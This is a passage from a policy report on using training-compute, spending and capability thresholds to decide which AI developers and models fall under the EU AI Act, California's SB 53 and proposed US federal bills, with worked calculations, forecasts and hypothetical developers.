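The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, even if the company kept only a tenth of the text. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion could let the company get back under the threshold by publishing its data.

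Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, is also counted unevenly. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model, but the compute used to generate private training data with it appears to count. A company that paid for a closed model's outputs may not know how many parameters the model has, so it would have to guess how much compute was used to generate them.

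Failed experiments do not count if the developer only learned lessons from them. The Commission's example is failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. The Commission does not expressly address large pre-training runs that fail, but its general rule suggests that such a run should not count if the developer abandons the weights and starts again. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute that produced that copy should count because the final model depends on it. Developers can also exclude the compute used for safety tests, red-teaming and training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

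These rules were still current in late August 2026, when the European Commission offered the July 2025 guidelines on its website. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them 18 July 2026, probably a slip for 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Modifying someone else's model

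The European Commission treats all later work by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the change is significant. As an indicator of significance, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

For the model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses more than this to modify the model becomes the provider of the modified version. Because the original is above 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission, which presumes that the new version also poses systemic risk. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, this much training would cost about $17 million, so most companies that fine-tune models will not reach the threshold. The Commission says that few modifications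 currently meet the test and that it is looking ahead to larger ones.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed figure would have treated similar changes to large and small models differently.

If the modifier of a systemic-risk model does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, they must use a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, not knowing the original figure makes the threshold almost four times stricter. Modifiers of closed models may often be in this position if large modifications become common.

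### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Providers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notification deadline may pass before training starts. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total, including after release. A model planned at 9 × 10^24 could exceed the threshold after a later round of reinforcement learning.

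The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, before training ends, forecasts of them. It can't rely on safeguards for this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

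The best argument for exempting a model above the threshold is probably that it is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, and it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company with a new model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a much stronger case in 2026 than in 2023. This softens the effect of the old threshold, but the company still has to notify the Commission and make its case.

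The provider's duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. California's definition has no equivalent procedure, so a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier model even if it performs poorly.

### Checking the developer's figures

The European Commission's process begins with the developer's own estimate of its training compute. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate.

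Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% margin is about ten weeks of growth. Their view is reasonable for the leading developers, whose largest models are far above 10^25. The margin matters more to companies close to the threshold, because it could decide whether they have to notify the Commission.

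Heim and Koessler also argued that outsiders, such as cloud providers, could verify compute without learning a developer's secrets. One of the Commission's own estimation methods shows how far this could go:

training compute = number of chips × time × top speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run actually achieves. A cloud provider knows the other three quantities but may not know utilisation. In the earlier example, 25,000 chips ran for 1,000 hours and performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, out of a possible 9 × 10^25 at top speed. The provider could therefore use its records to prove that the run stayed below California's threshold, but could not rule out a total well above the reported figure.

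Those records might not show whether the chips were training the model, running experiments or serving customers. A developer might also split its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of the total. Google and Meta own chips that their AI laboratories use, so there may be no independent provider to ask.

The Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission can also fine a provider that failed to notify it when required, but it first has to suspect that the model is above the threshold. Outside estimates of training compute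 could raise that suspicion, but there appear to be none for the newest closed models.

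## Does training compute track danger closely enough?

Even an accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if models above the threshold tend to be more dangerous than those below it. Heim and Koessler argue that they do because compute is linked to capability and capability to harm, but both links have exceptions.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, called compute thresholds shortsighted in an early critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises her argument, thresholds assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support, and they ignore performance gains made after training. Hooker also denied that risk always rises with compute. Ansari goes further, calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier".

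That is probably right, but defenders of thresholds such as Heim and Koessler need compute only to correlate with capability strongly enough to show which models deserve a closer look. The case for thresholds depends on how quickly that correlation is weakening and whether better-written laws can make up for the decline.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, and the requirement falls threefold a year. Two years later it takes:

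10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it takes:

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Both results are below California's threshold, and the second is also below the EU's.

Nobody knows with much confidence how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The estimates probably differ in part because researchers track different capabilities and don't all count gains from better data. The difference matters to a legislature because the compute needed falls tenfold in about 25 months at the lowest rate, 15 months at sixfold a year, and less than seven months at the highest. At the highest rate, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.8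 × 10^22 FLOP two years later, which is less than the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

Leading developers also use the better algorithms, and they apply them to ever larger training runs. The most capable models therefore stay above the compute threshold, so regulators still learn of new capabilities when they first appear. Over time, however, the same capabilities can be reached with less compute, and the threshold misses the models that do so.

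How much this loss matters depends on the kind of danger. By the time a small company can train a model that is good at hacking, defenders may have had a better one for two years and used it to fix their software. If a small company's model can help someone make a biological weapon, defenders' having a stronger model does much less to protect the victims.

### Distillation and reuse

A developer can build a model from an existing one by fine-tuning it, reusing parts of it, enlarging it, or distilling it into a smaller one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines how well the law deals with these methods. Biden's order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's rules are clearer, since they count the compute used both for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic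 data.

Counting everything still leaves some strong models below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which a model with 400 billion active parameters wrote one trillion:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for training

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the synthetic data

The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a deployed model's capabilities from the training run that first produced them. A law could also count the large model's training compute, but then almost any company that trained on another model's answers would exceed the threshold, however weak its product.

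For many distilled models, a second risk assessment arguably adds little if the original developer has already assessed the risks and the smaller model is no more capable. The third draft of the EU's code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, took this approach with "safely derived models". *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, lists the draft's conditions. The original must have completed the code's risk process, the new model must not score higher than the original on general benchmarks, and the changes must not weaken the safeguards. The company must also understand the original's design and risks, and the draft assumed that it does if the original is open-weight or the company's own.

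An outsider who distils a closed model would struggle to meet that last condition, and may not want to preserve the model's safeguards. The resulting model could be capable, poorly protected and cheap to train, and a compute threshold would probably miss it.

### More computation at inference

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference compute, which can improve a model's answers without further training, would undermine rules based on training compute. Ansari found that the EU Act, Biden's order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI all ignored inference. Developers usually have to train a model to reason at length, and both the EU and California count that training. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that such training can improve performance significantly with very little data and compute.

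The same paper recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. It is hard to see how a compute threshold could do this. A model's total inference mostly reflects how many people use it, and the developer cannot know that before release. The inference spent on a single task says more about capability, but it is tiny compared with training. Take a model with 400 billion active parameters that makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time:

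2 × (4 × 10^11) × 1,000 × 100,000 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. At the chip speed and price in the earlier cost example, it would cost about $110. Adding it to the training compute would barely change the total, even if success depended on the extra attempts.

Barnett argues that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large computing clusters could produce them, and a government might already be monitoring those clusters. Monitoring them would help against someone running thousands of agents at once, but not against someone who needs to solve one difficult problem. A more direct remedy is to test models with as much inference as a determined user could afford. Regulators could still use the training threshold to choose which models to test, but they might miss a smaller model that performs well only when it has time to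 reason.

### Training across many sites

Splitting a training run among several data centres does not change the total number of operations. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is above California's threshold whether it was trained at one site or ten. Distributed training therefore makes undeclared training harder to find, but it does not weaken the link between compute and danger.

The existing rules depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. This is a minor problem with large, well-known companies, whose investors, employees and cloud providers would notice a frontier run, but a larger one with a developer determined to hide one.

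Technical change may help such a developer. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines than pre-training does, so it is easier to spread out. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would involve the government in more companies' affairs, and Barnett concedes that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. These measures would make most sense for a government that wanted to prohibit some training runs, but they are excessive for a law that asks developers to file reports. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

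### Narrow biological models

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences could help researchers design medicines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That exceeds the special threshold of 10^23 in Biden's order but is only about one eight-hundredth of California's threshold.

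Lowering the general compute threshold would not bring narrow biological models under the EU's systemic-risk rules or California's SB 53, because both apply only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler's argument also concerns general-purpose models. A language model's falling prediction errors are weak evidence of whether a protein model could help someone make a weapon.

Biden's separate threshold for biological models was a sensible way to draw attention to them, but a better rule might be based on the training data, for example on whether they include the sequences of viruses that infect humans. The rule would need to be narrow, because many developers of these models are university laboratories that could not meet the same requirements as OpenAI.

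### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

The thresholds can also cover too many models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed them by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed industry forecast (3.4-fold) and the annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold), with the forecast given three times the weight. They allotted 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

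Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest run of each year received between 5% and 50%. The rest followed the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. In each size range, the program drew models at random until it had used up the compute. They ran this 1,000 times to obtain the medians and 90% intervals below.

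| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

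The last row counts only each year's new models, while the other rows are cumulative, so its stability is less reassuring than it looks. A fairer comparison is between yearly increases: during 2028, the median for models above 10^25 rises by 48, compared with 15 new models near the frontier. That is still a threefold difference, and the gap widens each year.

The forecast is plausible but lightly tested. Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. That test was lenient because they had used data from the same years to build the model, and some of the intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

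The forecast counts also differ from the number of models the law would cover. They are based on a database from Epoch AI that includes only notable models, such as those with many users or citations. The forecast leaves out modified versions of existing models and models that companies use only internally, but it includes models that their developers may never offer in Europe.

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning cite this count, but it came too early to test their forecast. Epoch AI has also projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026 and well within their interval. However, the two projections are not independent, because both use Epoch AI's data and similar reasoning about how developers divide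 their compute.

Counting the models above a compute threshold may become harder as algorithms improve. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores that matched or beat those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, such as the original GPT-4. Small models can increasingly reach such scores, so a high score is becoming weaker evidence that a developer used a lot of compute.

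### The dispute over the EU threshold

In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August and asked for more EU support for European AI start-ups, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The industry submission in the German lobby register called for raising the threshold to 10^26 by the same date. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended, but admitted that a compute threshold could miss efficient models.

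Support for revising the threshold extended beyond governments that wanted to help local companies. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, favoured a revision and letting developers contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

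The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it makes large runs cheaper and more common, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a smaller run produce the same capability. The Commission has said in a question-and-answer document that it could change the threshold or add others.

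The Commission made the review a priority for 2026 and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described by LexisNexis. That order is questionable if the Commission would use those criteria to designate capable models below the threshold. The Digital Omnibus kept the Act's duties for general-purpose models on schedule but delayed many of the others, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains.

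France and Germany do not appear to have secured a change by late November 2026, and the European Commission is enforcing the rules with a threshold from 2023. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on 23 November of the independent experts who advise on enforcement. They discussed evaluations, cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but the account does not mention the threshold.

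### Raise it, lower it or index it?

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Grok-3 was the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP will be one twenty-fifth the size of the largest after two years. Those worried about regulatory burden will see an ordinary product that no longer needs special attention, and will want a higher threshold. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, matching the original model will take only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by then. People who worry about dangerous capabilities spreading to more developers will want a lower threshold, so that it still covers new models with those capabilities.

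Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would offset only about two years of growth in the number of models above it. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 77 models would exceed the current threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2026, while 24 would exceed the higher one. By the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed the higher threshold. The change would mostly help companies that train models between 10^25 and 10^26, which probably include European ones. The largest American developers would still be covered for their newest models.

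Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would cover many more developers, most of whose models would be harmless. To keep up with threefold annual algorithmic progress, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. At the prices used earlier, a run that size would cost about $0.8 million to $1.7 million, within reach of many start-ups and some universities. The regulator would have to find the few dangerous models among theirs. If algorithms keep improving, Barnett expects this kind of control to eventually fail altogether, for instance because a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

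A third option, described by Kumar and Manning, is to tie the threshold to the largest training run. Every three months, a regulator could identify the existing model trained with the most compute and apply extra reporting duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. This would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady without new legislation. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. If it was Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another developer had since trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP without disclosing it, the threshold should be five times higher. Smaller companies could not plan around a threshold that depended on a rival's undisclosed compute, and one exceptionally large run could exempt most of the industry from the extra duties.

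An indexed threshold also relies on the assumption that danger depends on how close a model is to the frontier. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether this is true. If a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of what its competitors can do, the rules should still cover it after someone else trains a larger one.

Using compute only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, avoids some of these difficulties. If exceeding the threshold leads only to a few tests and a short report, the regulator can keep the threshold low and quickly exempt harmless models from further duties. This is the best of the four options for limiting burden, provided the regulator has enough staff to review a growing number of models. But it misses efficient or distilled models that never reach the threshold.

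A regulator needs another way to cover those models, such as the Commission's power to designate models trained with less than 10^25 operations. That power is useful only if someone tests such models and reports the results to the Commission. California's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision, so it excludes any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is.

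## Should coverage depend on the model, the company or the capability?

Legislators who find training compute too crude a measure can instead cover every developer that spends or earns above a certain amount, or base coverage on what a model turns out to be able to do. Most of the American laws and bills combine a compute threshold with some measure of the company's size, and small differences in how they combine the two exempt very different developers.

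### Coverage by model

The best argument for a model-based test is that a developer and a regulator can both apply it early and get roughly the same answer. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same case for training compute as Heim and Koessler, that it tracks capability and is easy to measure. It adds that using compute could help align rules on models with rules on computing infrastructure. A model-based test also leaves out companies that only use AI or write ordinary software. A bank with thousands of programmers has nothing to report unless it trains a very large model itself.

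This argument was stronger when most progress came from larger pre-training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then find the leading companies by following scarce chips and electricity, and could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run. OpenAI's o1 model weakened the link between size and capability in September 2024, because its gains came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed that month, but beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

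### Coverage by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, want the law to apply to large developers as companies. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

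Supporters of regulating companies argue mainly that some of the danger comes from how a company works. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such sabotage. Regulators who assess each model separately could also approve both a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information, even though the two are more dangerous together.

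Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies according to their size because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A company that serves millions of people from its own servers and keeps updating its models resembles a bank. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models because the developer's later conduct hardly affects copies that others have downloaded.

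An entity-based rule also removes the need to define a "new model". If developers must report on each new model, the law has to specify how much retraining or added software makes an old model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report regularly on any major new capabilities in whatever they are training, storing or running, and disclose big decisions between reports.

Spending can be hard to measure, however. Under the sample clause, a company that also makes search engines and self-driving cars would have to decide which salaries, chips and buildings count as research on broadly capable AI. These choices wouldn't matter for a company that spends $10 billion, but they could determine whether one that spends about $1 billion is covered.

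A developer could also divide its spending among several companies to avoid coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tests such as those for common control in banking, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. The definition of a related company still needs careful drafting. California's law adds together companies under direct or indirect control, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) counts a company as an affiliate only if control runs through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, though this is probably a drafting error.

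The more serious weakness of entity-based rules is that small companies may eventually build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the rules may then be inadequate and that they "do not have any very good answer" for risks from models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and keep entity-based rules for the companies at the frontier.

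### The California Report's objection

Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, the group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was sceptical of generic thresholds based on the developer. By number of employees, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small, while an established company in another industry that is only trying out AI looks large. DeepSeek had also shown that a small company can build a very influential model.

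Most of these objections don't apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Bommasani and colleagues were objecting to customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, whereas this proposal uses a threshold for AI research spending. An insurer with 50,000 employees and a modest AI team would spend far less than $1 billion on that research. But the DeepSeek example still counts against the proposal, because a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups will also exempt an unusually efficient competitor.

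Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule, then checking how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. They cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning about letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. Developers can know a model's compute early, and outsiders can verify it fairly well, but it predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use the model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against using compute alone. If a law does use it, they think it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

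### Coverage by capability

A capability test measures the danger directly. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if its training was cheap or its developer is small. The test also doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve, and it can cover a dangerous distilled model while exempting a large but harmless one.

The difficulty with basing coverage on capability is finding a test that people trust. Bommasani and colleagues compare capability thresholds to the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million and is checked by laboratories. They call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would help a terrorist.

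The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP based partly on their capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include benchmark results and other capability evaluations, but also the number of parameters, dataset size, and the cost, time and energy of training. The Commission can also consider the model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model not covered by the numerical thresholds.

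If a law relied on capability alone, someone would have to evaluate a model to find out whether the law applied, but the law couldn't require the developer to do that evaluation until it applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. They also point out that dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They would consider a capability trigger for models that are clearly very dangerous, but only with caution.

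If compute is the first filter, a developer must test any model that exceeds the threshold, so the duty to test doesn't depend on already knowing what the model can do. The test results then determine whether heavier duties follow. A developer can't avoid testing by choosing not to estimate the model's compute, because it needs that estimate for its own budget.

Suppose developers finish 300 general-purpose models in a year, of which five are dangerous. A filter that selects 40 models, including four of the dangerous ones, cuts the number of evaluations from 300 to 40 but misses one dangerous model. Developers would still be tempted to run weak tests, so the law would also have to set minimum testing standards or require an outside evaluator.

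### The American coverage tests

The table gives the numerical tests in California's law, two federal bills and two proposals. California's figures come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

| Law or proposal | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum size for the basic duties; heavier duties above $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
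| Frontier Act | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum size for the lowest tier. "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both measured over the previous 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
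| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | Over $1 billion in AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one |

The revenue and spending figures in California's SB 53 and the Frontier Act include affiliates, as does the revenue figure in the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Frontier Act groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as closely related statutes. The Frontier Act figures come from the version introduced in July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revision on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed.

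Anthropic (2026) published its test in June as part of a policy framework for governments. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and a company must also meet one of the two financial conditions. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. It has since shared a draft federal bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

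California's legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed both the coverage of models below the compute threshold and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it cannot make them itself. It must favour definitions that a developer can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

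The Frontier Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Its revenue condition counts only money earned from the technology in the previous calendar year so, read literally, the bill would exempt every new model for its first months on the market. The government could reply that the "technology" is the whole product, such as a chatbot that has run on a series of models, and the bill's broad definition of an AI system partly supports that reading.

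### Three invented developers

The first developer is a start-up founded last year. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and in its first calendar year it earned $30 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI research and development.

The second is a large technology company that earns $40 billion a year and spends $12 billion of it on AI research and development. Thanks to better algorithms, its largest model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train but performs almost as well as the best models. The model brought in $2 billion last year.

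The third is a trading firm with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which it uses only to trade on its own account. In each of the past three years, the firm has earned $3 billion and has spent $600 million on AI.

All three are American, and the start-up and the giant also sell access to their models in Europe.

| Test | Start-up, 3 × 10^26 | Giant, 6 × 10^25 | Trading firm, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
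| California's SB 53 | Basic duties only | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| Frontier Act | Lowest tier | Not covered | "Large" tier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Unsettled |

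The start-up meets every compute threshold, but its low revenue keeps it out of the upper tiers in California and the Frontier Act and exempts it from the AI Kill Switch Act. Revenue is a poor measure of a company that spends 50 times what it earns. The Frontier Act would correct this fairly soon because it uses a 36-month revenue total, checked every month. At $2.5 million a month, the start-up would pass $50 million in just over eight months and enter the "large" tier. In California, if its revenue doubled every year, it would need five more years to exceed $500 million.

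The giant has no obligations under California's law or the Frontier Act, even though it is one of the richest developers in the world and has one of the strongest models, because both consider a company's size only after it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. At the two prices used in the earlier compute examples, training the model would cost between $42 million and $83 million, which is below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. But that bill counts the computing power used to develop the system, so the giant could still be covered if this includes experiments and failed runs. The model is well above the EU's lower threshold, though the giant could contest the presumption of systemic risk.

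The trading firm is exempt from the AI Kill Switch Act because it has no outside customers. California doesn't require outside customers, and its revenue test counts all income, so the firm has the heavier duties there. The Frontier Act would probably treat the firm as "large", since the act only requires that a foundation model be "used" in interstate or foreign commerce. The firm's three-year revenue of $9 billion is enough for the top tier, but its AI spending of $1.8 billion is not.

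It is unclear whether Anthropic's framework covers the trading firm. The firm spends too little on research to meet that condition, so coverage depends on whether profits from trades chosen by a model are "AI-derived revenue", which the framework does not define. The sample clause does not cover the firm, although Ball and Ramakrishnan give a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets as an example of a risk that model-based rules handle badly. Under the EU Act, coverage depends on whether purely internal use counts, which is unresolved.

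Suppose a fourth developer, a laboratory with 20 employees, distils a model that is very good at designing pathogens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP and a budget of $20 million. None of the numerical tests in the table would cover it. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Only the EU could regulate it now, by using its power to designate smaller models.

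### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

These results differ largely because the laws combine their conditions differently. A law that covers only large models made by large companies exempts more developers than a law with just one of those conditions. The extra exemptions are useful when a duty is expensive, because a small developer might be unable to afford it. They make less sense for a duty to tell the government what a model can do, since a company that has spent $1.5 billion can pay for some tests and a report.

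For those lighter duties, a better rule would cover any developer that either trains a model above 10^25 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. All three hypothetical developers would then have to test and report, if the law also covered internal use, and regulators could use the results to decide which needed stricter supervision. The spending condition would matter more as algorithms improved, because a large company would stay covered even if its best model fell below the compute threshold.

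A drawback of this rule is that the regulator would have roughly three times as many models to review as under a threshold of 10^26, by Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. Many would come from companies well behind the frontier, and the regulator would have to release those from review quickly to keep the burden small.

The 20-person laboratory would still not be covered unless the regulator could designate its model based on test results. If the laboratory published the weights, any competent evaluator could run those tests, but the model could no longer be recalled. If it kept the model private, the regulator would probably learn of it only through an employee, a cloud provider or an accident.

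## What do the needs for data, talent and capital mean for the design of rules?

A laboratory that falls below every compute and spending threshold still needs data and skilled people, so a government could try to regulate those inputs instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI on whether outsiders can detect each one, keep people from using it, measure it, and trace it to a few suppliers.

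| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
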